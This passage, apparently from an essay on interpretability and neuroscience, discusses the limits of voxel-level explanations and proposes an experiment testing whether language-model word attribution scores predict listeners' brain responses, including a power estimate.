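Even a correct explanation may be incomplete. When Antonello and colleagues tested two explanations for the same voxel, usually only one succeeded. They also suggest that a voxel with the explanation "birthdays" may respond to social gatherings in general rather than to birthdays specifically. A paragraph about a birthday party can't distinguish between these possibilities, but a story about a wedding or a birthday spent alone could.

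More stories would show more precisely what a voxel responds to, but not how the brain produces the response. A voxel might respond to "food preparation" because the reader imagines cooking, recognises words for ingredients or remembers a kitchen. All three explanations would pass the same test. Researchers could also write text that distinguishes between them, but only after someone has proposed them.

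### A test for attribution scores

None of these experiments tested a score for an individual word. Tuckute and colleagues came closest with their gradient-edited sentences, because the same gradients could have served as attribution scores. They showed that gradients through an encoding model can point to changes that raise brain activity in new people. But they measured the response to the whole sentence and didn't compare the effects of changing high-scoring and low-scoring words.

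Suppose the claim is that a listener relies on "key" to anticipate "pocket" because an attribution method gives "key" a high score. To test it, researchers would have to change "key" and measure the response to "pocket". They would also need a rival prediction, since almost any theory of language implies that changing an important word will affect what a listener expects. Two language models that disagree about which word matters could supply one. A suitable experiment might go as follows:

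1. Find sentences in which two models give the last word about the same probability but credit different earlier words. For "pocket", model A might give its highest score to "key" and model B to "locked".
2. Replace those words in the models' input. Keep only the sentences in which the probability of "pocket" changes as the scores imply, so that the scores are faithful for these sentences.
3. Prepare the same replacements for listeners. "Pen" could replace "key", and "closed" could replace "locked". The new words should match the old ones in length, frequency and part of speech, and the recording of "pocket" should be identical in every version.
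4. Play the sentences to new people, with each person hearing only one version of each sentence. Record their brain activity with electrodes or magnetic sensors, because fMRI is too slow.
5. Compare the results with predictions that the researchers wrote down in advance.

The main measurement would be

difference = change in response after replacing "key" − change in response after replacing "locked"

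The difference should be positive if listeners rely on the same words as model A and negative if they rely on the same words as model B. Here "change" means how much the response changes, whether it rises or falls. A difference near zero would support neither model, provided the experiment had enough data to detect a difference.

"Key" comes three words before "pocket" and "locked" comes nine words before it, so the response to a word that replaces "key" might still be fading when "pocket" arrives. To balance this, the word with the higher attribution in model A should come first in half the sentences and second in the other half. The researchers should also compare both models with simpler predictors, such as how recent each word is, how common it is, and how often people guess "pocket" when they see each version without its last word.

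If the average difference were a fifth of its standard deviation across sentences, the experiment would need about 200 independent sentences to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 0.05 threshold. That number is manageable, since three of Tuckute and colleagues' participants each read 1,500 sentences over three sessions, although recordings from electrodes are harder to obtain.

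The steps also separate the possible reasons for failure. If replacing "key" doesn't affect model A as the word's score implies, the score was unfaithful. If the model's output changes but the listeners' responses don't, the score may accurately describe a quirk of the model. If recency or word frequency predicts the listeners' responses as well as the score does, the stimuli may still be confounded.

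If the responses instead consistently follow model A more closely than model B and the simpler predictors, that would be good evidence that listeners' expectations depend on the same words as model A's. It still wouldn't show that listeners combine those words by anything like attention.
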